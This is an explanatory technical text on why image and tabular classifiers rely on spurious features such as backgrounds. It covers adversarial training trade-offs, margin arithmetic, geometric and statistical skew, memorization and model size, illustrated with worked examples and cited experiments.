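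They then tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a sequence of three to six chunks of random letters, with a number before and after each chunk. A chunk contributes the number after it minus the number before it, or zero if that is negative, and the label is the last digit of the total. In one version, every training sequence also had a chunk with a special string of letters, whose contribution alone was enough to give the label. The network scored 100% on new sequences with such a chunk and 10.26% on those without one, about what guessing among ten digits would give. It had not learned the full rule, even though that rule was correct for every training sequence.

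In another version of the training data, the second number in the last chunk was always larger than the first. Accuracy was 99.93% on sequences that kept this pattern and 14.68% on those that broke it. The network could have learned the rule from the other chunks, but it failed to apply it to the last one. So covariate shift can also make a model miss a core feature when no spurious feature is involved. Both tests are extreme because the training data contained no exceptions.

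### Adversarial examples, corruption and planted triggers

An adversarial example is also an input that somebody has changed without changing its label. The attacker uses the model to search for a small change, often too small to see, that causes an error. A change of background is usually obvious and need not be chosen with the model in mind. It causes errors because the background was correlated with the label in training. Both kinds of error may still have a common source. Some researchers think adversarial errors occur because models use predictive but fragile patterns that people cannot see.

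Random corruption, such as noise or blur, damages both the animal and the background. It involves no search and leaves the association between cows and grass intact, since cows are as likely to stand on grass in blurred images as in sharp ones.

A planted trigger is much more like the grass behind the cow. Someone adds a pattern to part of the training data so that it appears with a chosen label, and a model trained on those data may then predict that label whenever the pattern appears. Liu and colleagues show that the trigger fits the definition of a spurious feature because it predicts the chosen label in the altered data but has no bearing on the label elsewhere.

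*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. People introduce some of the second kind on purpose, and the survey's harmless examples include watermarks that identify a model's owner and datasets for research on shortcuts. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the triggers that attackers plant in training data can't be distinguished from features already there without strong assumptions about the data. A developer who finds that a model responds to an odd pattern therefore can't tell from the data alone whether someone planted it.

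### When protection against attacks increases reliance on backgrounds

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which the developer keeps generating such examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that this often increases the model's reliance on spurious features. If adversarial errors came from those features, adversarial training should reduce that reliance.

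They begin with a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features, where only the core features affect the outcome. The attacker may change the input by an amount δ of size at most ε. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under the worst such change is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + 2c\,\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_q + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2, \qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

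Here σ_θ is the model's typical error without an attack, and ‖θ‖_q measures how far the attacker can shift the output per unit of ε. Adversarial training may increase σ_θ somewhat in order to reduce ‖θ‖_q.

Training a model to resist adversarial changes to its input can make it rely more on spurious features. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly always equal in training. A model can put weight 1 on the core feature, or ½ on each, and predict almost equally well. Under an ℓ₂ limit, which caps the overall length of the change at ε, an attacker can move the output of the core-only model by ε but that of the mixed model by only about 0.71ε, because the change has to be split between two features. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each feature separately, the attacker can change both by ε, so the output of either model can move by ε. But if the spurious feature varies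 on a scale three times as large, a model can use it alone with a weight of ⅓, and the attacker can then move the output by only ε/3. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ₂ training increases reliance on spurious features, and that ℓ∞ training does so only when those features have the larger scale.

The experiments on real images compared twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with two ordinarily trained networks. The twenty networks covered two architectures, two kinds of limit on the perturbation and five values of ε.

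| Test | ℓ₂ models that did worse than ordinary ones | ℓ∞ models that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: accuracy lost when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: gap between aligned and conflicting groups | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, and the ResNet-50 with the largest reported relative loss, an ℓ₂ model, lost 18.9%. The evidence against ℓ₂ training is strong, but for ℓ∞ training, the counts of five and six out of ten are close to what chance would produce.

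Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could make a model look worse on any shifted test. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on ordinary ones. For ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruption, the ratio was roughly the same for all models. For ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and positions, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained models. The extra loss of accuracy thus seems specific to shifts that break the associations in the training data, though ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background.

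Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse effect by tinting small images so that the tint correlated with the label. Networks withstood adversarial attacks better when the correlation was stronger, as long as it also held in the test images. So some spurious features help networks resist attacks, though they acknowledge that these may not be the features that earlier researchers blamed for adversarial errors.

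Later work partly confirms the trade-off. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and finds that, within one architecture, increasing robustness to attacks reduces robustness to natural changes. But its tests of natural robustness aren't limited to spurious features, so they do not show that backgrounds cause the trade-off.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which the trade-off between adversarial and distribution robustness disappears. They study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label and how cleanly each feature separates the two classes. They fit the classifier, perturb the training data against it, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data,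 and compare the accuracy of both on test data where the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. When the training correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes better, both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations lower accuracy. But ℓ∞ perturbations can raise it when the correlation is moderate, or when the core feature separates the classes better. They find the same pattern with ordinary adversarial training.

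Wang and colleagues use only synthetic data, and the perturbations in their main calculation are very small. They acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real images are, so a developer cannot yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help or hurt on a given dataset.

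## How a change in the feature becomes an error

A classifier that uses both the animal and the background has to combine them into one score. The simplest way is to add them:

$$h(x) = w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}} .$$

Here x_core is positive when the animal looks like a cow and negative when it looks like a camel, and x_sp is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Training sets the weights w_core and w_sp. The classifier answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Real networks compute far more complicated features, but most add them up in a last layer of this form.

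The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The *margin* is y·h(x), the label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the input moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary.

Take a cow on grass, and suppose that w_sp is positive, so that grass counts towards "cow". Both terms then add to the margin m. If somebody replaces the grass with sand, the core term stays the same and the background term changes sign. The photograph loses the support of the grass and also acquires the opposition of the sand, so the new margin is

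$$m' = m - 2\,|w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}}| .$$

The prediction fails when 2|w_sp·x_sp| exceeds m, or equivalently when the background contributed more to the margin than the animal did. Suppose the background contributes 0.9. If a blurred cow contributes 0.6, the margin is 1.5 on grass and −0.3 on sand, so the classifier labels it a camel on sand. If a sharp cow contributes 2.0, the margin falls from 2.9 to 1.1 and the classifier still labels it a cow. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change either prediction, because only their relative size matters.

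Training determines how large w_sp becomes, as the next section explains. In the linear problems that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the hardest training cases have a margin of about 1, and w_sp approaches 1 as conflicting examples become rare. Changing the background then lowers the margin of such a case from about 1 to about −1.

For a cow that starts on sand, the same arithmetic runs the other way, and moving it to grass raises its margin by 2|w_sp·x_sp|.

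If this account is right, a network that errs on an unusual background should still detect the animal but give it the wrong name. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They trained segmentation models to label each pixel of a Waterbirds picture as landbird, waterbird or background. One training set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and scene. The other was almost the same size, but 95% of its birds were on the matching scene. The test set was balanced in both cases.

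With a ResNet-50 and ordinary training, the stronger correlation raised the share of bird pixels that the model assigned to the wrong kind of bird from 5.7% to 12.6%. The share it mistook for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The other seven combinations of network and training method showed the same pattern. In some pictures, the model labelled one part of a bird as a landbird and another part as a waterbird, so the background does not always affect the whole bird in the same way.

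### Two cues, one of them stronger

Suppose cows and camels are equally common in a set of photographs. The animal's visible shape indicates the right label in 85% of the photographs, and the background does so in 95%. The two cues are independent given the label, so among cows, a misleading shape is as common on sand as on grass.

Code each cue as +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". By Bayes' rule, the Bayes-optimal predictor adds the logarithms of the odds that each cue provides, which gives a score of the form above:

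$$h(x) = \ln\tfrac{85}{15}\;x_{\text{core}} + \ln\tfrac{95}{5}\;x_{\text{sp}} \approx 1.73\,x_{\text{core}} + 2.94\,x_{\text{sp}} .$$

The background always has a larger weight than the shape, so it determines the prediction when the two conflict. A cow whose shape and background both indicate "cow" has a margin of 4.68. On sand, the margin falls by 5.89 to −1.21, and the classifier predicts "camel".

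The classifier therefore gives the same answers as a rule that looks only at the background, and has the same accuracy, 95%. The shape affects only its confidence. When the cues agree, the odds that they are right are 85/15 × 95/5, or about 108 to 1, and the classifier gives its answer a probability of 99%. The cues disagree in 18.5% of photographs. The background is right and the shape wrong in 14.25%, and the reverse is true in 4.25%. In these cases the classifier gives the background's answer a probability of 14.25/18.5, or 77%, which is correct for the training data.

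Suppose the background's hit rate, the share of photographs in which it points to the right label, changes to q in deployment. The shape still points to the right label 85% of the time, and no animal's label changes, but the probability of each label given both cues does change (the second sense of "unchanged" in the previous section). The classifier still follows the background, so its accuracy is q.

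| Background's hit rate q | Trained classifier | Shape alone | Best possible classifier at this q | Background right when the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (as in training) | 95% | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85% | 90% | 2% |

The classifier does at least as well as one that uses only the shape until q falls below 0.85, so in this example using the background is a mistake only if the shift is larger than ten points. At q = 0.1 the background is informative again, but its association with the label is reversed. A classifier fitted to that deployment would predict "camel" for grass and be right 90% of the time.

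The last column shows the classifier's confidence. When the cues disagree, the classifier gives the background's answer a 77% probability whatever q is, because nothing in a single photograph shows that the hit rate has changed. At q = 0.5, that answer is right only 15% of the time. The average confidence over all photographs falls from 95% to 88%, while the accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Confidence falls only because the cues disagree more often, so a developer who monitored it would miss most of the loss in accuracy.

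Networks seem to behave similarly under a related shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares two changes that reduced an image classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average when the cause was visible corruption, such as noise or blur, but by only 9.9 points when the cause was new subtypes of the classes it had learned. New subtypes are not spurious features, so this is evidence only by analogy, though the image looks normal under both kinds of shift.

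### The same arithmetic in coloured MNIST

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce coloured MNIST to two bits. One represents the digit, which matches the label 75% of the time, and the other represents the colour, which predicts the label better in training. With labels of ±1 and predictions anywhere between, they find the predictor that minimizes the average squared error. The sign of its prediction always follows the colour, so when colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss, half the average squared error, is then 0.985. Predicting from the digit alone gives a loss of 0.375, and answering zero for every image, which amounts to making no prediction, gives 0.5.

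The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the real images was slightly more accurate than a rule that follows colour alone. It scored 87.4% instead of 85% in training, and 17.1% instead of 10% in the test. No rule based on colour and digit can beat 85% in training, so the network had probably memorized some individual images. To score above 10% in the test, it must have gone against the colour on some test images. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) varied how often colour matched the label in the test and found that accuracy after ordinary training fell as the test moved away from the training environments, as expected from the table.

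Kamath and colleagues also describe a case in which the shift changes no decisions. Here the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour 75% or 80%. The fitted predictor follows the digit in every image and uses the colour only to adjust its confidence. If the colour's agreement with the label falls to 10%, accuracy stays at 90%, but the squared loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. The predictor's outputs imply a 97% probability of being right when digit and colour agree and 72% when they disagree. After the shift, it is right in only half the images where they agree and in 99% of those where they disagree. Counting errors would not reveal this change, but anyone who acted only on the most confident predictions would be relying on the least accurate ones.

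### A small change in the mix of cases

Models that rely on shortcuts are mostly not fragile to small changes in how often each kind of case occurs. People often say these models are fragile to "subtle changes", but that could also mean a small change to one input or to all inputs.

Let q again be the share of aligned cases. If A_aligned and A_conflicting are the accuracies on aligned and conflicting cases, the weighted mean from the first section becomes

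$$\text{Acc}(q) = q\,A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflicting}} .$$

Suppose a classifier gets 98% of aligned cases and 60% of conflicting cases right. If q falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its accuracy falls from 96.1% to 94.2%, a loss of 1.9 points. The loss is always the fall in q times the gap between the two accuracies, here 38 points, so there is no threshold at which performance collapses. Even a classifier that uses only the background, with a gap of 100 points, loses just one point for every point by which q falls.

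The loss looks larger when measured by the number of errors. Among 1,000 cases, errors rise by about half, from 39 to 58, because the number of conflicting cases doubles from 50 to 100. The risk for each case is unchanged, though, so a cow on sand has a 40% chance of being misclassified both before and after the shift.

An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues on tabular data gives measured values for the formula. The task was to classify people into a lower or higher obesity range from their height, weight, habits and other details. Public transport use was almost unrelated to the label. With both coded as +1 or −1, they matched for about 47% of people. A linear classifier trained on these data gave public transport hardly any weight and classified every test case correctly.

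The researchers then drew a biased training set, with 581 people for whom public transport agreed with the label and 10 for whom it did not. The classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of aligned test cases but only 57.2% of conflicting ones. The biased set was about half as large as the original training data, but that can hardly explain the difference, since the classifier did so well on the aligned cases. The formula gives an average accuracy of 98.8% on data with the biased mix and about 77% on data with the original mix. This drop of more than 20 points results from q falling from 98% to 47%. A five-point fall in q would have lowered the average by only about two points.

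Like the guarantee for worst-group accuracy, the formula holds only if the cases within each group look the same as before.

### A small change to one input

For a single input, the effect is all or nothing. The average may hardly move while one photograph goes from right to wrong, and the margin determines which photographs do. If the spurious feature can take intermediate values, a change of size Δ against the label lowers the margin by |w_sp|·Δ, so the smallest change that causes an error is

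$$\Delta^{*} = \frac{m}{|w_{\text{sp}}|} .$$

With w_sp = 0.9, the feature must change by 1.67 before the model misclassifies the blurred cow, which has a margin of 1.5. That is most of the way from full grass (+1) to full sand (−1). For a cow so well hidden that its margin is only 0.1, the change needed is 0.11, which might be a dry patch in the meadow. Unless w_sp is very large, small changes to the feature cause errors only on inputs that the model could barely classify.

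The size of Δ is only weakly related to how large the change looks. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays covers very few pixels, but moving it may change the feature completely. Other features, such as a meadow, can occupy most of the picture, so changing them is easy to see.

Conflicting cases have the smallest margins because the background's contribution counts against them. A cow on sand has a margin 2|w_sp·x_sp| smaller than that of the same cow on grass, even if the model classifies both correctly. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds a matching difference in fully trained networks. Applying the same perturbation to every training input flipped the predictions on conflicting examples far more often than those on aligned ones. Kumar's explanation is that the network fits the aligned examples with a shared rule but fits each conflicting example through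 details specific to that input. Because the perturbation did not swap one background for another, the result is about thin margins in general and does not measure reliance on the background.

### A small change to every input

A new camera or a different scanner setting alters every input, so unlike a change in the mix, it can move all the margins. The number of errors then depends on how many margins are close to zero. If the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, 2.3% of them are below zero, and that share is the error rate. Lowering every margin by 1 raises the error rate to 15.9%, and lowering every margin by 2 raises it to 50%. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) calculates errors this way for normally distributed features, with the error rate defined as the probability that the score has the wrong sign after the mean of the spurious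 features has moved.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this kind of change on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They added a line through the middle of the third colour channel of every image and trained a 20-layer ResNet. At test time they made the line brighter, as a camera fault might, and accuracy fell by at least 27%. The line is a spurious feature under their worst-case definition because the best predictor would ignore it, although it was not associated with any class and so did not help predict the training labels.

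They explain the failure by the way in which the line and the picture share a channel. The third channel also contains a faint copy of the picture, which helps to identify the object, so the network gives the channel some weight. It thereby gives weight to the line as well. Their two-number model of this makes the mechanism exact. Let the core feature be x_core = y, and let the line's brightness x_sp be −0.5 or 0.5 at random. The classifier sees the pair (x_core, x_core + x_sp). The second number always has the right sign, so the linear classifier with the largest margin uses both:

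$$h = 0.8\,x_{\text{core}} + 0.4\,(x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}) = 1.2\,x_{\text{core}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}} .$$

The weight of 0.4 on the line causes no errors while the line's brightness stays within its training range. If the brightness rises above 3 in every input, the classifier gets every case with y = −1 wrong and classifies the cases with y = +1 by a larger margin than before. A brighter line raises every score, so it can cause new errors only when y = −1.

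A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers erased the picture from the third channel and left only the line, brightening the line no longer affected accuracy. Random Gaussian changes at test time did not cause the failure either, presumably because they did not match the pattern of the network's weights. The network became more robust when half of its training images had a horizontal line instead of a vertical one.

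The line was thin, but its brightness changed greatly between training and testing. Nagarajan and colleagues trained with the line at a setting of 0.2 or 1 and tested settings from −4 to 4. At a setting of 4, the line was brighter than in training by three to four times the black-to-white range left for the picture in that channel.

Their second experiment changed the tint of photographs of cats and dogs. They removed the red channel and divided each image's intensity between blue and green, with 95% in blue for bluish images and 95% in green for greenish ones. Cats and dogs were equally likely to be greenish. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish, but all the test images were, and accuracy fell by at least 20%. It fell less when 10% of the training images were greenish.

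Nagarajan and colleagues locate the spurious feature in the difference between the blue and green channels, even though tint and label were unrelated and the usual account of shortcuts therefore seems not to apply. Blue plus green gives the same picture under either tint, but blue minus green gives 0.9 times the picture in a bluish image and −0.9 times the picture, a negative, in a greenish one. A pattern of weights that separates cats from dogs in the difference therefore works on almost every training image but favors the wrong class once the tint changes. Suppose this pattern contributes c to the margin of a bluish cat. Tinting the cat green changes the contribution to −c and lowers the margin by 2c, as in the formula for the background. Here the change can lower the margins of both cats and dogs, because the negative reverses the evidence for both.

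This argument is informal. A simpler description of the failure is that a network relying mostly on the blue channel receives the picture at 5% of its intensity instead of 95%. Relying on blue in this way amounts to giving the sum and the difference equal weight, so the evidence shrinks almost to nothing without changing sign. Both descriptions explain why training on so few greenish images left the network unprepared.

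Another of their experiments used a change that people cannot see, unlike the change from blue to green. They gave handwritten digits a second channel of faint pixels, each with a value of 0 or 0.1. The labels were +1 and −1, and in the two training environments each pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time. A single pixel is therefore nearly useless for prediction, but each image has 784 of them. If each is chosen independently, adding them up gives the right label more than 99% of the time, even at 55% agreement. At test time, every pixel disagreed with the label, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Although the change was invisible, it was statistically drastic, because hundreds of weak cues reversed together in every image.

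## Why training produces reliance on spurious features

The simplest reason a trained model relies on a spurious feature is that using the feature lowers the training loss. In the previous section's example, the background indicated the correct label more often than the animal's shape did. More training data would only bring a classifier closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which also follows the background.

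This explanation works when the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Coloured MNIST was designed this way, because its makers flipped some of the labels and the colour helps to predict which ones. In many other tasks, the spurious feature adds no information beyond the core feature, but trained models rely on the spurious feature anyway.

### How a penalty on large weights creates reliance

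Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a task that lies between these two. The label is a weighted sum of core features plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but not with the noise, so they would not improve a prediction made from the core features and their true weights.

To measure reliance, they pair the spurious part of one input with the core part of another. For example, they put a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. If the model's output still varies with the label of the first picture, it can only be because of the background. With a tilde marking the borrowed core part, the measure is the covariance

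$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{sp}}),\; y\big),$$

which is zero for a model that ignores the spurious features.

The model is a linear regression fitted by minimizing the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The second term is a *regularization* penalty, which developers add to keep the weights from following the noise. Without it (λ = 0), and with at least as many examples as features, the fitted weights are

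$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon ,$$

where X holds the training inputs, ε the label noise and w* the true weights. The true weight of every spurious feature is zero. The noise term is as likely to push a weight up as down, so 𝒞 is zero on average over the noise. It can differ from zero in a single training set, but it is close to zero when the examples far outnumber the features.

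With a penalty, this no longer holds. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of α between them, and let the true weights be 1 and 0. In their large-sample formula, the spurious weight is

$$w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2},$$

where τ is an effective penalty that equals λ when data are unlimited and is somewhat larger otherwise. For α = 0.9, the weights are as follows.

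| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | 𝒞 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty sums the squared weights, so a single weight of 1 adds 1, while two weights of ½ add only ½ in total. When two features nearly always move together, splitting the weight between them lowers the penalty and hardly changes the predictions. A very strong penalty shrinks all the weights, including the one on the spurious feature, but the model then predicts almost nothing.

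A developer would normally choose the λ that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data. As λ rises from zero, the benefit of damping the noise is at first proportional to λ, while the harm from shrinking the true weights grows with λ², so a small penalty always helps. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the best λ lies in the range where 𝒞 is positive and still rising. The proof assumes normally distributed data, uncorrelated core features of equal variance, and many more examples than features. Under these conditions, tuning λ carefully on ordinary data guarantees some reliance on the spurious feature, because a blue background helps to predict boats when boats in the test data also have blue backgrounds.

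### Why a few exceptions make the shortcut cheap

In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so neither noise nor missing information forces a model to use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a model might still use a spurious feature in a task without these complications. They set conditions that should make the task easy for a linear classifier. The core feature determines the label, has the same distribution in every environment, and is unrelated to the spurious feature among cases with the same label. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the model receives it as an input separate from the core feature.

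The simplest version has four kinds of case: the core feature is y, the correct label, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1. Ordinary training of a linear classifier on data that it can fit perfectly moves, given enough time, towards the *max-margin classifier*. This is the rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here the aligned and conflicting cases require

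$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 .$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0. This is true even if only one case in a million conflicts, because the max-margin classifier depends on which cases occur, not how often. So the four-point version of the cow problem does not reproduce the failure.

Real images differ from this because some show the core feature less clearly than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to increasingly large samples of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, without any spurious feature, and found that the norm of the weights (their overall size) grew with the sample. They suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. For instance, if the core value of a half-hidden cow is 0.01 instead of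 1, a classifier needs a core weight of 100 to give it a margin of 1.

The hardest example is probably an aligned one, because most examples are aligned. Suppose that the hardest aligned cow has a core value of 0.01 and the hardest conflicting cow has a core value of 1. A classifier that ignores the background then needs a core weight of 100, although a weight of 1 would be enough for the conflicting cases alone. The max-margin classifier instead has a core weight of about 1.98 and a background weight of about 0.98, so the norm of its weights is about 2.2 instead of 100. The grass supplies nearly all the margin for the hardest aligned cow, and the conflicting cows have core values high enough to outweigh the sand. But the classifier will later mislabel as a camel any cow on sand with a core value below about 0.5.

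Nagarajan and colleagues call this *geometric skew*. Write w_all for the smallest core-only weights that give all training cases a margin of 1, w_min for the smallest that do so for the conflicting cases, and r for the ratio of their norms. For a spurious feature with values ±1, their theorem in its informal version is

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1, \qquad r=\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}.$$

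In the example r is 0.01, so the theorem guarantees a background weight of at least 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. This lower bound is uninformative for r above ¼. The upper bound is 99 in the example, which is too large to be useful, but it becomes informative as r approaches 1. At r = 0.95, the background weight can be at most about 0.05. Between these extremes, the theorem does not determine how much a classifier relies on the background.

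The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the argument may extend to neural networks. In one test, a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour correlated with the class. Its accuracy fell by at least 10% when that correlation changed.

### Why the first steps of training matter

The max-margin classifier is what training would reach after unlimited time. In the four-point problem, it gives the background no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent (the method that lowers the loss in small steps) still gave the background considerable weight after long training. They call the cause *statistical skew*.

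At the start, all weights are zero and every example has the same loss, so each has an equally large effect on the weights. The core weight grows at a rate of 1. If a share p of the examples is aligned, the background weight grows at a rate of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p = 0.95. As the margins grow, the losses shrink, and so do the later corrections to the weights.

For the four-point problem one can solve the equations exactly. With the loss e^(−margin) and steps so small that time t is continuous, aligned cases have a margin of ln(1 + 2pt) and conflicting cases a margin of ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). Half the sum of the two margins is the core weight, and half the difference is the background weight. For p = 0.95 this gives:

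| Time t | Core weight | Background weight | Background as a share of core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

In this example the background weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never shrinks. Its share falls only because the core weight keeps growing like ln t. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly prove that, for every easy task without geometric skew, the background's contribution relative to the core feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Halving the share therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

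In the four-point problem, the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, so the model never misclassifies a case. Statistical skew only reduces the margins on cases where the two features conflict. It causes errors when the spurious feature takes larger values in deployment than in training, or when the core feature is weaker.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that aligned with the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then built a second training set by duplicating the aligned images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so both sets have the same geometry. Networks trained on the 10-to-1 set were still more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature's strength and its correlation with the label. This held for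 digits with an extra channel that was all on or all off, and for CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low because the sets contained only 5,000 distinct images.

The two skews also account for all of linear classifiers' reliance on spurious features in these easy tasks, since Nagarajan and colleagues' upper bounds on that reliance shrink to zero when both skews disappear. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend this claim to harder tasks or deep networks.

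### Memorizing the exceptions

A positive background weight need not cause errors, as the four-point problem shows. Puli and colleagues therefore asked when a classifier relies on the shortcut more than on a core feature that determines the label. In their data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The spurious feature z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input is

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,],$$

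where B is a number greater than 1 and δ consists of d − 2 random values that have nothing to do with the label. Reading the second entry gives the right answer every time.

A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300 classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of about one billionth. On test data with ρ = 0.1, where the shortcut usually points to the wrong label, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy was about 90% on aligned test cases and about 30% on conflicting ones.

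The random values make this possible, because a classifier can use them to memorize individual examples. Suppose only one of the 1,000 cases conflicts with the spurious feature. A weight of 0.17 on that feature adds 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 to the margin of each aligned case and subtracts 1.7 from that of the conflicting one. The classifier can offset this by setting the weights on the random values to 0.01 times the conflicting case's random values, times its label. This adds about 3 to that case's margin, because the squares of its 298 random values sum to about 298. The other cases have unrelated random values, so their margins typically change by only about 0.17 in either direction.

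The classifier now has a margin of at least 1 on every training case without using the core feature. The norm of its weights is about 0.24, compared with 1 for the rule that uses the core feature. The memorized pattern doesn't help on a new conflicting case, so the classifier gets it wrong.

Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the max-margin classifier. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of conflicting ones. Then the classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, meaning that

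$$B\,w_{\text{sp}} > w_{\text{core}},$$

with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough and

$$0<k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first condition makes conflicting cases rare, the second gives the model enough random values to memorize them, and the third makes the shortcut large enough that a small weight on it suffices. Under these conditions, accuracy on new conflicting cases is at most 50%. About 100 of the experiment's 1,000 cases conflict, which is right at the theorem's limit of n/10, so the experiment does not cleanly match the theorem. Its result suggests that the effect extends beyond the conditions the proof covers.

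None of the conditions requires more parameters than training examples. The experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 examples, and the theorem still applies when d is smaller than n, provided k is small enough.

Training settings also affect whether a network reaches this kind of solution. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training differed by 20 points between two combinations of step size and weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. The better run used larger values of both and did best after 13 passes through the data, when the loss was still about 0.4 in both the aligned and the conflicting groups. Puli and colleagues argue that the larger values kept the margins from growing towards the max-margin solution. A penalty on weights can therefore reduce reliance on the spurious feature here, although it creates that reliance in Bombari and Mondelli's regression. A plausible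 reason is that their regression has more examples than features, so even without a penalty there is no memorization to prevent.

### Where model size comes in

A model is *overparameterized* when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. In their 2020 paper on such models, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the group with the highest error, even as their average error fell. The experiments gave examples from rare groups more weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally.

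| Reweighted training | Worst-group test error of the best small model | Worst-group test error of large models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models could not fit all the training data; on CelebA, the smallest misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. Errors on the rare groups counted heavily, so lowering the loss meant finding patterns that worked in all groups. A large model can instead rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. Its loss on the exceptions then approaches zero, so giving them more weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues note that reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same max-margin classifier when a linear classifier can fit all the data.

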